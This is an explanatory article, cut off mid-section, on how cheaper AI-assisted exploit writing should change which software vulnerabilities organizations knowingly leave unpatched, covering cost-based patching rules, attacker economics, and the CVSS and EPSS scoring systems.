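# How cheaper attacks should change which software vulnerabilities organizations leave unfixed

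## Why organizations leave vulnerabilities unfixed, and how attack cost enters the decision

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not permit, such as reading private files or running commands. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives an identifier in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and practitioners call the catalogued flaw a CVE. For example, CVE-2008-4250 is a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the Conficker worm used to spread between computers from late 2008. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit, or at least none that anyone has seen used in an attack.

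The software's maker normally publishes a corrected version (a patch), which every organization that runs the software then has to install. Few organizations keep up, and the known vulnerabilities that an organization has not yet fixed make up its backlog. Some remain because nobody has got round to fixing them. Others remain because a manager has decided to leave them unfixed, for some months or for good, and has recorded the decision. This record, called a risk acceptance, typically names the system, the reason, the person responsible and a review date.

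A sensible decision to leave a vulnerability unfixed rests on a judgment that an attack is unlikely or would do little harm. Attackers have historically needed skilled people to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and much of security economics holds that the expense of this labor kept attacks on most vulnerabilities rare. AI systems now do a large part of this work. Whether an organization's past decisions still make sense depends on how it factored in the attacker's costs.

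### How common acceptance is

In September 2026 the software firm Chainguard commissioned a survey of 1,300 security leaders at director level or above. Hinton (2026) reported in *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* that 54% said their organization knowingly leaves high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities unpatched at least sometimes, and 58% said the same of low- and medium-severity ones. Most respondents (77%) expected an attacker to exploit a vulnerability at their organization within a year.

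Among companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 66% admitted to leaving serious flaws open, compared with 27% of those under $250 million. Chainguard attributes the difference to large enterprises more often having formal risk programs, in which someone assesses a flaw and approves leaving it open. Small companies may leave just as many flaws open without having decided to.

The reasons also differ by size. Small companies most often cited a lack of capacity, such as difficulty testing a patch before installing it (59%, compared with 45% at the largest firms). At the largest firms, 46% said that revenue-generating work takes priority, and 48% said that patching disrupts operations too much. Money was a lesser obstacle. Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, adds that 70% of respondents found it easy to get a budget for defense against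 AI-driven threats, while 39% had bought tools they were not yet using.

Chainguard sells hardened open-source components, so it has an interest in the finding that companies cannot solve the problem by patching. The survey question is also imprecise, because a firm that once accepted a flaw on a test machine and a firm that has accepted ten thousand flaws on live servers would both answer "at least sometimes". The survey supports the claim that knowingly accepting flaws is common, especially in large firms, but it cannot be used to estimate how many flaws firms accept or how dangerous those flaws are.

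Other figures from 2026 show a similar pattern and also come from companies that sell security products. Datadog (2026) found that 87% of organizations were running software with known, exploitable vulnerabilities. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the scanning company Detectify on 1,293 firms, in which 86% to 97% of the open critical and high flaws had been open for more than 90 days. These percentages describe the accumulated backlog rather than typical repair time, because a snapshot of open flaws rarely includes those fixed within a week but always includes those never fixed.

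Organizations leave some findings unfixed without anyone having assessed them. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not confirmed. An organization that does this takes on the risk without reasoning through it, and has no recorded decision to revise when circumstances change.

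### The defender's rule

The reasoning behind a considered acceptance is a comparison of two costs. Let p be the probability that an attacker successfully uses the vulnerability over some period, L the loss if that happens, and c the cost of fixing it. The product pL is the expected loss. The organization should fix the vulnerability when

pL > c

and may reasonably leave it otherwise. The cost c covers more than the price of a patch, which is often free. It includes the staff time for testing, the downtime while machines restart, and the chance that the update breaks something the business relies on.

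Suppose that patching a billing server costs $8,000 in testing and a weekend outage, that a successful attack would cost $2 million, and that the probability of one in the coming year is 0.1%. The expected loss is $2,000, less than the cost of the patch, so the organization does better to leave the flaw open. The probability would have to rise fourfold, to 0.4%, before the patch paid for itself. This factor is the break-even multiplier, c/(pL), where c is the cost of the patch, p is the probability of a successful attack, and L is the loss from one. It measures how much the expected loss can rise before patching becomes worthwhile.

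Suppose the organization has a thousand such flaws. Fixing them all would cost $8 million, and leaving them all open has an expected cost of $2 million a year. Leaving them is still cheaper, even though the organization should expect about one successful attack a year. If some common cause multiplied all thousand probabilities by five, the expected cost would rise to $10 million a year, and all the flaws would at once become cheaper to fix than to leave. An organization that reviews each accepted flaw separately, on the anniversary of its acceptance, would be slow to notice.

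Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb gave the defender's problem its classic form in 2002, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They ask how much a firm should spend, where the rule above asks only yes or no. In their model an information system has a probability v of succumbing if someone attacks it, and spending z on security lowers that probability to S(z, v). The firm chooses z to maximize

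[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

where L is now the loss multiplied by the probability of an attack. The best z is the point at which one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For the two families of functions S that they studied, the best z never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without any spending. Other researchers have since built functions for which that limit fails. The general lesson has lasted better: a rational firm stops well short of perfect security and leaves some holes open on purpose.

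Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of an attack as given and unaffected by the firm's spending. The simple rule does much the same with p. But p depends on the decisions of attackers, who have costs. In practice, few organizations estimate p. Most use a substitute, usually CVSS, a severity score that weighs the difficulty of an attack, or EPSS, a probability learned from past exploitation. The effect of attackers' costs on p therefore influences these organizations' decisions only through the substitute, if at all.

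### The attacker's rule

An attacker who wants money faces a calculation of the same kind. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as the profit per victim, times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. It helps to split the profit per victim into its parts. Let F be the fixed cost, which the attacker pays once however many victims follow, and N the number of targets within reach. For each target the attacker spends m, the per-target cost, succeeds with probability q and gains g on each success. The attack pays when

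N(qg − m) > F

Suppose an attack costs $20 per target, succeeds against 5% of targets and brings in $2,000 per success. The attacker earns an average of $100 per target, or $80 after the $20 cost. If the exploit costs $50,000 to build, the attacker needs 625 targets to break even. If AI reduces that cost to $2,000, the attacker needs only 25. Attacking a specialist product with 300 customers would therefore lose money with the $50,000 exploit but be profitable with the $2,000 one, even if the product and its customers stayed the same.

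Lowering F can't make an attack profitable once the per-target cost m exceeds $100. Each attempt then costs more than it brings in, so the bracket is negative and the attacker loses money even if the exploit is free.

| Per-target cost m | Average profit per attempt | Targets needed if F = $50,000 | Targets needed if F = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $80 | 625 | 25 |
| $60 | $40 | 1,250 | 50 |
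| $90 | $10 | 5,000 | 200 |
| $120 | −$20 | never pays | never pays |

Cutting m changes little when m is already small compared with qg. A drop from $20 to $10, for example, lowers the target count from 625 to 556. But a cut that brings m from above qg to below it opens up an attack that would previously have lost money however cheap the exploit was. The effect of reliability also depends on how close m is to qg. Carlini and colleagues remark that if a tenth of attempted exploits fail because a language model reported a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. This is roughly right for cheap attempts. When m is $20, a fall in q from 5% to 4.5% reduces the profit per attempt from $80 to $70, but when m is $90, the same fall wipes out the profit.

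Under this rule, a fall in F mainly matters for flaws that nobody has yet built an exploit for, and these are the flaws organizations have felt most comfortable accepting. Attackers often take exploits from public code, or buy or rent them, so once somebody has built a reliable exploit, the next attacker pays a small fraction of what it cost to build. If working exploit code is already in circulation, F was low before AI, and cheaper exploit-writing changes the defender's p very little.

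The rule does not describe spies or saboteurs, who are not attacking for money. A state agency that wants a particular company's files will spend far more than any sum in the table, so an organization that such an agency is likely to pursue should never have relied on the cost of an attack to deter it.

### Why most vulnerabilities went unattacked

The economics of the attacker grew out of the observation that most people came to no harm in a given year, even though their systems had many weak points. This was hard to reconcile with the assumption, common in security textbooks, that an intruder would use any available way in, so that a system was only as strong as its weakest point. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explained the lack of harm by looking at the attacker's returns over the whole population. An attacker who goes after people in bulk has to make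 a profit on average across everyone attacked, so a method that works well on one person can lose money when applied to a million. For example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so knowing it would occasionally open an account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than those few accounts are worth.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argued that attacks requiring effort on each victim are worthwhile only if they earn more than the average mass attack. They therefore suit only victims who are both unusually valuable and visibly so. Because wealth and fame are very concentrated (fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, by Herley's figure), such an attacker does best to ignore nearly everybody.

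Finding the right victims is expensive. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, considers a case where one target in 10,000 is viable, meaning that the attack would both succeed and bring in money, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then pick targets by some visible feature that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among the rest. If one target in 100,000 is viable and one attempt in ten must succeed, the feature has to be 10,000 times more common. With the article's example classifier, the attacker would then reach less than 1% of the viable victims, though the rest are just as exposed. In the attacker's rule, q is low unless the attacker pays to raise it, and that payment is added to m.

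The attacker must then turn access into money, which Herley thought was the harder part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who accept a transfer and forward the money in a way that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limited what thieves could earn, however many passwords they collected. Infected computers sold for $100 to $180 per thousand on the underground market. At that price, an attacker who had spent $50,000 on an exploit and nothing else would have to infect roughly 280,000 to 500,000 machines to recover the money. Herley concluded that total cost, including finding victims and cashing out, was the "principal brake on attacker effort".

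These prices are more than a decade old, and ransomware has since changed the calculation. Herley mentioned it as a possible strategy that works best on people without backups. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues described it as the dominant business: it earns a lot per victim, it works on any machine that stores data, a ready market supplies the tools, and criminals get around backups by threatening to publish the data they copied. So g rose and m fell well before AI could write exploits. This weakens any argument that applies Herley's numbers to 2026, though the structure of his argument does not depend on them.

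Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci put the brake somewhere else. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015) they proposed that mass attackers avoid building new exploits for as long as the old ones still earn. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, set this out in full. An attacker has an exploit that works on some share of the world's machines. As owners install patches, the share shrinks, and so does the income. Building an exploit for another vulnerability costs a lumpy sum C up front, while keeping an existing exploit going costs next to nothing. The attacker therefore waits, and the best time to wait is

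T* = (1/δ) · log[ C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N ]

r is the revenue from each machine, N the number of target machines, Δθ the additional share of them that the new exploit could reach, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more, and less if each machine brings in more revenue or if there are more machines that the old exploit could not reach.

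One prediction is that attackers will hardly ever exploit a second vulnerability in the same version of the same program, since the first exploit already works on every machine running it. Others are that attackers will prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and that the wait will be at least 100 to 400 days at ordinary discount rates.

The three researchers tested this on records that the security company Symantec collected from more than a million computers over up to three years, containing some two million attack signatures. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the later attack used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. It usually did, in all four types of software they examined. A machine became more likely to face a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. For browser plug-ins, the data followed the predicted order,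 with new exploits for new versions more common than second exploits for the same version. For server software, the difference between those two nearly vanished, which matters because servers make up much of what an organization has to patch. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* had already reported that one vulnerability accounts for the great majority of attacks on any given software version. Criminal toolkits also fit the pattern, since the kits behind millions of attacks each carried only a handful of exploits, around three or four in the later years that *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) covers.

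This meant that an organization could fix the few vulnerabilities attackers were actually using and leave most of the others, and it gave risk acceptance a theoretical basis. But the data end in 2013 and come from an antivirus company's customers, so they are weak evidence about network equipment or business servers exposed to the internet. Attackers may have kept reusing old exploits because new ones were expensive, as the model holds. They may equally have done so because the old exploits already gave them more victims than they could turn into money, as with the password thieves who were short of mules. Attackers in that position would have ignored a new exploit even if it were free. Attackers' preference for simple vulnerabilities somewhat supports the model, but simple exploits are also more reliable, and reliability is worth paying for whatever the cost of development.

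Allodi, Massacci and Williams also note that if the cost of weaponizing a new vulnerability falls to zero, their model reduces to the traditional one, in which attackers exploit every vulnerability.

### The argument that AI makes neglected software worth attacking

Several researchers think that AI is now lowering the cost of attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that a program with 10,000 users is usually less well protected than one with 10 million, so an exploit for it is cheaper to build, but not a thousand times cheaper. Human attackers therefore targeted popular programs, which kept less popular ones safe. A language model that finds simple bugs for a few dollars removes that protection, because an attacker could then collect thousands of easy bugs in obscure products instead of one hard bug in a famous one.

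Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people confined attackers to either a few rich targets or crude automated campaigns, and that defenders came to rely on this shortage without saying so. They argue that AI agents end the shortage. The agents need not be good hackers, because an attacker who can try thousands of systems at almost no extra cost profits even from a low success rate. Old embedded devices and barely maintained web services become worth breaking into, and they often connect to more important systems. An organization that accepted a flaw in such a device because "nobody attacks those" may have left open a path to its main network. Both p and the loss L in the defender's rule would then be larger than the organization assumed in its record.

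They also expect per-target costs to fall, as Carlini and colleagues do. A human criminal cannot profitably read through every victim's files, so ransomware attackers make the same crude demand of everyone. Carlini and colleagues used half a million public emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron to test whether a language model could do the reading. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. It cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, against $1.50 for the older tool, and they estimate that it is worth using if a password brings in more than about 40 cents. The experiment covers only the search for valuable material after a break-in, not negotiating with the victim, laundering the proceeds or avoiding arrest.

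Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may be slow to adopt these tools, because a real intrusion needs stealth and discipline and an unpredictable agent could expose its owner. They reply that phishing kits and exploit frameworks were also unreliable at first but spread because they were cheap. The comparison is fair, but those tools lowered the cost of reaching each additional victim. They are weaker evidence about a tool that mainly makes exploits cheaper, which is a separate part of the attacker's costs.

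The two older theories give different forecasts. If the work-averse model is right that the labor of building exploits kept most vulnerabilities out of use, then cheap exploits should bring a wide spread of new attacks, many of them on obscure products and on flaws that have sat in backlogs for years. Many accepted vulnerabilities would already have passed their break-even multiplier. If Florêncio and Herley are right that attackers run short of profitable victims and of ways to cash out, then most cheap exploits should go unused, and attacks should stay concentrated on a few vulnerabilities until AI also makes the rest of the crime cheaper. Both theories describe years when F and m were high and most of the backlog went unexploited, so the lack of attacks alone cannot show whether the labor of writing exploits was what held attackers back.

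## CVSS: a severity score that weighs the difficulty of an attack

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns and maintains it. The first version appeared in 2004, and organizations now use both version 3.1, released in June 2019, and version 4.0, released in November 2023. In both current versions, a score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and 0.1 to 3.9 is low.

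The effort an attack requires lowers the score slightly, in two ways. The base score, the number vendors and databases usually publish, is lower for flaws that are harder to attack. An optional adjustment then lowers it further if nobody has produced an exploit.

### How version 3.1 builds a score

An analyst, usually at the software's maker, describes the flaw by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. Four of them concern the difficulty of the attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* assigns a weight to each value and multiplies the weights:

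Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (the access an attacker needs beforehand) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (whether a victim must do something) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

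Three other metrics describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means whether the attacker can read data, change it, or shut the system down. Each counts 0.56 for high harm, 0.22 for low and 0 for none, and they combine as

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The eighth metric, scope, records whether the flaw also harms components outside the vulnerable one. If it does, the formulas change slightly and scores tend to rise.

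A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of the system has an impact of 5.87. If anyone on the internet can attack it without an account or a victim's help, its exploitability is 3.89 with low attack complexity, so the total is 9.76 and the score is 9.8. With high complexity, the exploitability falls to 2.22, the total to 8.09 and the score to 8.1. High complexity takes 43% off the exploitability but only 17% off the score, because the impact stays the same.

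These weights come from expert judgment, not data on attacks. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it reproduced that sorting to within half a point. The 0.44 for high complexity therefore can't be read as a probability of success, and it isn't based on an attack rate that AI could have made out of date.

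The optional adjustment multiplies the base score by a factor for exploit code: 0.91 if no exploit exists or it is only theoretical, 0.94 for a proof of concept, 0.97 for code that works in most situations and 1 for reliable, widely available tools. A base score of 9.8 with no exploit becomes 8.92, which rounds up to 9.0. In version 3.1, a flaw that nobody has managed to exploit therefore scores only 0.8 less than the same flaw that a worm is spreading through, and both are rated critical.

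### What high complexity covers

In version 3.1, attack complexity is high when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so that the attacker must invest "some measurable amount of effort" before expecting success. For example, FIRST says the attacker may have to learn details of the target, such as its configuration or a shared secret; make the exploit more reliable, by trying repeatedly or overcoming defenses; or get into the network path between the victim and the service the victim is using.

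A footnote adds that the metric does not measure how much effort is needed. An extra hour and an extra six months of work both count as high complexity. The metric also leaves out skill, so an attack that succeeds every time has low complexity, whatever the attacker had to know. If an expert spends three months turning a flaw into an exploit that then works on every machine, the flaw has low complexity and the same base score as if the exploit had taken an afternoon to write. The base score therefore omits most of the up-front work of an attack, which is the part AI is reducing fastest.

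FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only security measures that the attacker must get around, such as address space randomization, which puts a program's data at unpredictable places in memory so that an exploit can't rely on a fixed location. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions the attack depends on that aren't security measures. One is a race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in the right order within a short interval.

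The split makes it easier to see which obstacles depend on scarce labor.

| Obstacle | Metric in version 4.0 | Effect of cheap skilled labor |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around built-in defenses | Attack complexity | Weakens it: this is mostly engineering, and attackers can often reuse the result |
| Learning the target's configuration | Neither, if reconnaissance is enough | Weakens it: an agent can do the research for each target |
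| Obtaining a secret specific to the target | Attack complexity | Mostly leaves it: each target needs a further successful attack |
| Winning a race condition | Attack requirements | Changes it little: a simple script could always repeat the attempt |
| Getting into the victim's network path | Attack requirements | Leaves it: the attacker still needs the position |

The last column is a judgment about what each obstacle consists of, and it has exceptions, such as a better-designed exploit that can win a race in fewer attempts. Still, it can help an organization choose which accepted risks to review again. The reason for accepting a flaw is weaker than it was if the exploit would have to defeat memory protections, but it still holds if an attacker would have to sit between two machines in a locked data center. Both cases have the same complexity value in version 3.1, so a reviewer has to read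 the description of the flaw to tell them apart.

A version 4.0 score doesn't separate them well either. The formula groups attack complexity with attack requirements and distinguishes only between flaws with neither obstacle and flaws with at least one. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a remote, full-control flaw starts at 9.3. Placing the system behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding an intrusion prevention system, which raises the complexity, lowers it to 7.7. Adding an attack requirement as well leaves the score at 7.7. The difference does appear in the vector, the line of abbreviations that lists each metric's value alongside the score.

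Version 4.0 also simplifies the adjustment for exploit code, now called exploit maturity. The possible values are "attacked", "proof of concept" and "unreported". If no value is entered, the formula uses "attacked", although FIRST estimates that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits. FIRST therefore urges organizations to look up each flaw and lower the score where they find no exploit.

This advice becomes riskier to follow as exploits become easier to write. An organization that uses only the published base score already assumes that attackers have an exploit, so its ranking doesn't change. An organization that followed FIRST's recommendation and marked thousands of flaws as unreported has lowered their scores because no exploit was known. That made sense when building an exploit took an expert several weeks. It makes less sense if an attacker can build one soon after deciding to use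 the flaw, so the organization should check these entries more often or stop lowering the scores of flaws on exposed systems.

One metric in the new version directly concerns the labor an attack requires. An analyst can mark a flaw as automatable if attackers can reliably automate reconnaissance, building the exploit, delivering it and running it. AI may make more flaws automatable. But the metric is optional and does not affect the score.

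### Whether CVSS understates likelihood

A governance director at the software security firm Black Duck argues in a TechRadar opinion article that AI has broken CVSS. According to the director, the scores combined impact with likelihood, and the likelihood estimate worked because writing an exploit took skill and time. When a flaw had high complexity and no public exploit, defenders concluded that they could wait. The director argues that they can no longer wait, because AI tools can turn a published description into working exploit code, and that they should prioritize any well-documented flaw on an exposed system. The article includes no measurements of how often the tools succeed.

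FIRST, which maintains CVSS, had already answered this argument in its *User Guide* (2019), which states that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The guide tells organizations to add information about threats and about their own systems. The scoring formula supports this reading. Because CVSS adds impact and exploitability instead of multiplying them, a nearly impossible attack can get a substantial score even though its expected loss is close to zero. A flaw that gives an attacker full control but requires physical access, a complex attack, administrator privileges and a victim's cooperation still scores 6.0. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, but that leaks only limited information, scores 5.3. Treating these scores as likelihoods is a mistake with or without AI.

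FIRST's documents give the criticism some support. They explain that network attacks get a higher weight because there are more potential attackers, which is an argument about likelihood, and they describe the exploit code metric as a measure of the likelihood of attack. The TechRadar article is therefore right about exploit code, because the lack of an exploit is now less reassuring. Its argument about complexity is weaker, because that metric did not measure skill in version 3.1. Even if AI removed every obstacle behind a high-complexity rating, rescoring the flaw as low complexity would raise its score by less than two points.

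### Cutoffs

Small differences in score matter when an organization fixes everything above a cutoff and leaves the rest. The best-known cutoff comes from the payment card industry. According to FIRST, merchants that process cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. The leak of limited information described earlier scores 5.3 with low complexity, so a merchant must fix it, but only 3.7 with high complexity, so a merchant may leave it. If the complexity consisted of engineering work that AI now does cheaply, the merchant is leaving open a flaw that is about as easy to attack as one it has to fix. The same thing happens at a cutoff of 7.0, where a remote flaw that exposes all of a system's data scores 7.5 with low complexity and 5.9 with high.

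Cutoffs also ignore most of the defender's rule. A flaw scored 9.8 has the same score on an isolated test machine as on a server that holds customer records, and the score doesn't include the cost of the patch. *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an AI agent that re-graded 75% of 9,967 cloud security findings marked high. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource, which a base score can't take into account. Many cloud findings are configuration mistakes rather than CVEs, so the percentage may not carry over to a patching backlog, but it suggests that a fixed cutoff directs a lot of labor to flaws that matter little.

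Errors in the other direction, where attackers exploit a flaw with a low score, are rarer but do more harm. *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS* (Alum, 2026) lists flaws under attack around the start of November 2026. One in ESXi, VMware's software for running virtual machines, scored 2.7. One in an Ivanti product scored 4.3, one in WordPress was rated low, and one in the website software Drupal had no score. The security company that published the list chose its examples to make a point, and four cases from one week can't show how often low-scoring flaws come under attack, but they do show that a low score doesn't guarantee safety. EPSS uses past exploitation to estimate the likelihood of attack, which CVSS leaves out. In June 2026 the US government stopped basing federal patch deadlines on CVSS.

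### Flaws that are dangerous only in combination

CVSS rates each vulnerability separately, but an attacker can use several in sequence. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens describes a web application test in which he found three problems in an afternoon. The first, rated medium, let him make the server send requests, but only to internal addresses. The second, rated low, leaked the names of internal machines. The third, rated informational, was that the server had broader permissions in the company's cloud account than it needed. Together they gave him credentials for the cloud environment, and he reported them as a single critical finding.

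The loss of this information is partly deliberate. FIRST tells analysts to score only the harm they are confident an attacker can cause with the flaw. Its guide gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends a crafted request. The flaw scores 7.5, for loss of confidentiality alone, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login page. If the login page is open to the internet, the attacker gains full control, which would score 9.8.

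FIRST allows analysts to score a chain of flaws by combining the easier attack conditions with the worse impact. In its example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user cooperates, and works out to 6.3. Another lets someone who can already run code on the machine take it over, and works out to 7.8. Used in sequence, they score 8.8. An organization that fixes only flaws scoring 8.0 or more would leave both open, although fixing either would break the chain. FIRST offers this method as guidance rather than as a formal metric, and the analyst has to know that both flaws are present. A software maker scoring its own product can't know what else a customer runs.

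Stephens, who runs a security consultancy, thinks that sorting by severity used to be tolerable because chaining flaws together took a skilled person's time, so attackers saved it for valuable targets. A network with 300 open medium flaws has 44,850 possible pairs, nearly all of them useless to an attacker, and an agent can test far more of them than a person can. Each network has its own mixture of weaknesses, so the search has to start again for each victim, and agents lower that per-target cost.

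The evidence for this is thin so far. Stephens relies on his own use of AI tools and on figures from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, which published his article and sells services for sorting such reports. One figure, a 540% rise in reports of prompt injection (where an attacker's text takes control of an AI model), shows that people are finding more of these flaws, but not that anyone is chaining them. Rapid7, which sells vulnerability management tools, proposes in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) adding information about chaining to vulnerability records. This would help with chains that researchers have already found, but the combination Stephens used depended on one company's own application and cloud settings, which a public catalogue doesn't cover.

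The easier remedy for a backlog is to ask what each accepted flaw would give an attacker with a foothold and an attacker without one. If two systems are connected, a flaw that provides a foothold on one and a flaw that requires a foothold on the other make a possible chain. Fixing the smaller group of flaws, or separating the systems, removes many of these pairs at once.

### The US database stops scoring most flaws

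Many organizations get their scores from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than from the software's maker. For years its analysts tried to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE, but they gave up that aim on April 15, 2026. NIST (2026) attributes the change to the number of CVEs submitted, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The analysts processed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind.

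According to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* (2026), NIST now gives priority to three groups of CVEs: those on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order treats as critical. The database still lists all other CVEs, but NIST adds information to them only when it accepts a user's emailed request. NIST also set aside its unprocessed CVEs from before March 2026, about 29,000 by Tenable's count. It no longer routinely adds its own score when the organization that submitted the CVE has supplied one.

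A rule such as "fix everything at 7.0 or above" never applies to a CVE that no one has scored. Tenable, which sells a competing rating, writes that such a flaw is practically invisible to most automated tools. It also warns that most new CVEs will lack a severity score. That goes further than NIST's notice, because many suppliers provide their own scores. Where they don't, and the software treats a blank as zero, the organization accepts the flaw without anyone having decided to. The organization should treat a missing score as unknown and have a person review the flaw, at least for systems that face the internet.

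Where the supplier's score is the only one, nobody routinely checks it. NIST has compared suppliers' choices with its own, and agreement varies. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software* (2025) covers 40 CVEs with eight metrics each and records agreement on 212 of the 320 values, or 66.3%. For the mapping company Esri, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Environmental Systems Research Institute, Inc* (2026) records agreement on 297 of 320, or 92.8%. In one HCL flaw, the only dispute was whether an attack would reach beyond the vulnerable component. The flaw scores 4.6 with HCL's answer and 5.4 with NIST's. That gap is about half the difference between high and low attack complexity, and a disagreement of that size moves many flaws across a cutoff.

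The cutback does less damage to organizations that used the score as one input among several. The database never supplied information about threats or a customer's own systems, so anyone who wanted that information already had to find it elsewhere. Kip Boyle, a security instructor quoted in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* (2026), argues that a company whose patch deadlines depend on someone else filling in the scores never had a risk-based program. He would rely on the supplier's score, check it against the company's own circumstances, and give more weight to evidence of real attacks.

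## EPSS: a probability learned from past exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published CVE a daily estimate of the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores for free, and the company Empirical Security builds the model that produces them. According to CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), more than 120 vendors have built EPSS into their security products, so an organization may be sorting its backlog by these scores simply because its scanner does.

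EPSS is the closest thing most organizations have to a published value for p in the defender's rule. Its statistical model is fitted to records of attacks, so it can reflect changes in attackers' behavior only after those changes appear in the records.

### How the model produces a score

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) explains the design of EPSS version 3, which starts from a record of attacks. Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation run networks of sensors, some guarding real systems and others imitating vulnerable machines. When traffic matches the pattern of a known attack, the sensor logs the CVE and the date. Any attempt counts, even one that fails or hits a machine without the flaw. From July 2016 to December 2022, the sensors logged attacks on 12,243 CVEs, 6.4% of all those published.

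The team then described every CVE with 1,477 variables. Most of these (1,096) identify the vendor. The others include the type of weakness, phrases from the description, the CVSS metrics, the flaw's age, the number of recent mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published exploit code. To find combinations of variables that tended to come before attacks, an algorithm builds a series of decision trees, each a set of branching questions about the flaw. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors.

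For the final test, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data from the year to October 2022, scored every CVE as of December 1, and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors logged over the next 30 days. The first version of EPSS forecast exploitation over the first year after a flaw's publication. Practitioners found this impractical because they plan one round of patching at a time, so later versions use the 30-day window.

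Scores change daily because the inputs do, so a flaw's score can rise soon after someone publishes an exploit for it. The relationship the model has learned between inputs and attacks stays fixed until its makers release a new version, as they did in March 2023, March 2025 and June 2026.

The makers also check calibration, which is how well the probabilities match what happens. For example, attackers should go on to attack about one in ten flaws scored near 10%. In the December 2022 test, the match was close across the range of scores. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162. Giving every flaw a 4% probability, roughly the share of CVEs attacked that month, would have produced a score of about 0.04. Scores that are calibrated over the whole catalogue may still be poorly calibrated for parts of it, such as flaws in medical devices.

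### Where the attacker's effort enters

The variables capture the hours, skill and money that an attack takes only through proxies, and published exploit code is the most direct. When such code exists, somebody has already covered most of the fixed cost F in the attacker's rule. The same is largely true when a penetration-testing tool covers the flaw. The CVSS metrics add attack complexity, which leaves out most of the work of building an exploit.

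These proxies are crude. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that attempt exploits, criticizes EPSS for counting exploit code without checking that it works. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) adds that the model uses data on exploits from the code-sharing site GitHub but not on their popularity. Both weaknesses matter more when exploit code is easy to write. People may publish a lot of code that doesn't work, which would make published code a weaker sign of attacks. Attackers may also write working exploits and keep them private. For version 5 of EPSS, Empirical Security improved the software that sorts published exploit code, which helps with code that doesn't work but not with private exploits.

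### The chance of an attack somewhere

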